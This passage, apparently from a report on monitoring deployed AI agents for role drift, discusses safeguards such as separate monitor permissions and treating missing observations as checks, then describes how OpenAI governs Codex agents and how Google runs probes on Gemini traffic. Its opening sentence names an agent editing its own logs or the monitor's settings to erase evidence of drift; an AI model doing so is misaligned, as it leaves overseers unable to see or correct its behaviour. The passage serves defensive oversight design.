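An agent that can edit its own logs or the monitor's settings could remove evidence of drift, intentionally or not. The monitor therefore needs separate permissions, and a missing observation should trigger a check instead of counting as an unflagged turn.

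### What developers describe

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* describes how OpenAI governs its coding agents. OpenAI aims to keep them inside technical boundaries, let low-risk actions proceed quickly and make higher-risk actions explicit. It also keeps telemetry on what the agents do. A hidden-state model could use these records as its observations, but OpenAI can keep them without estimating a hidden state. Google's probes in Gemini run on live traffic, but Google uses them to detect misuse by users. Neither practice is evidence that a developer uses a hidden-state model to track role drift in deployed agents.
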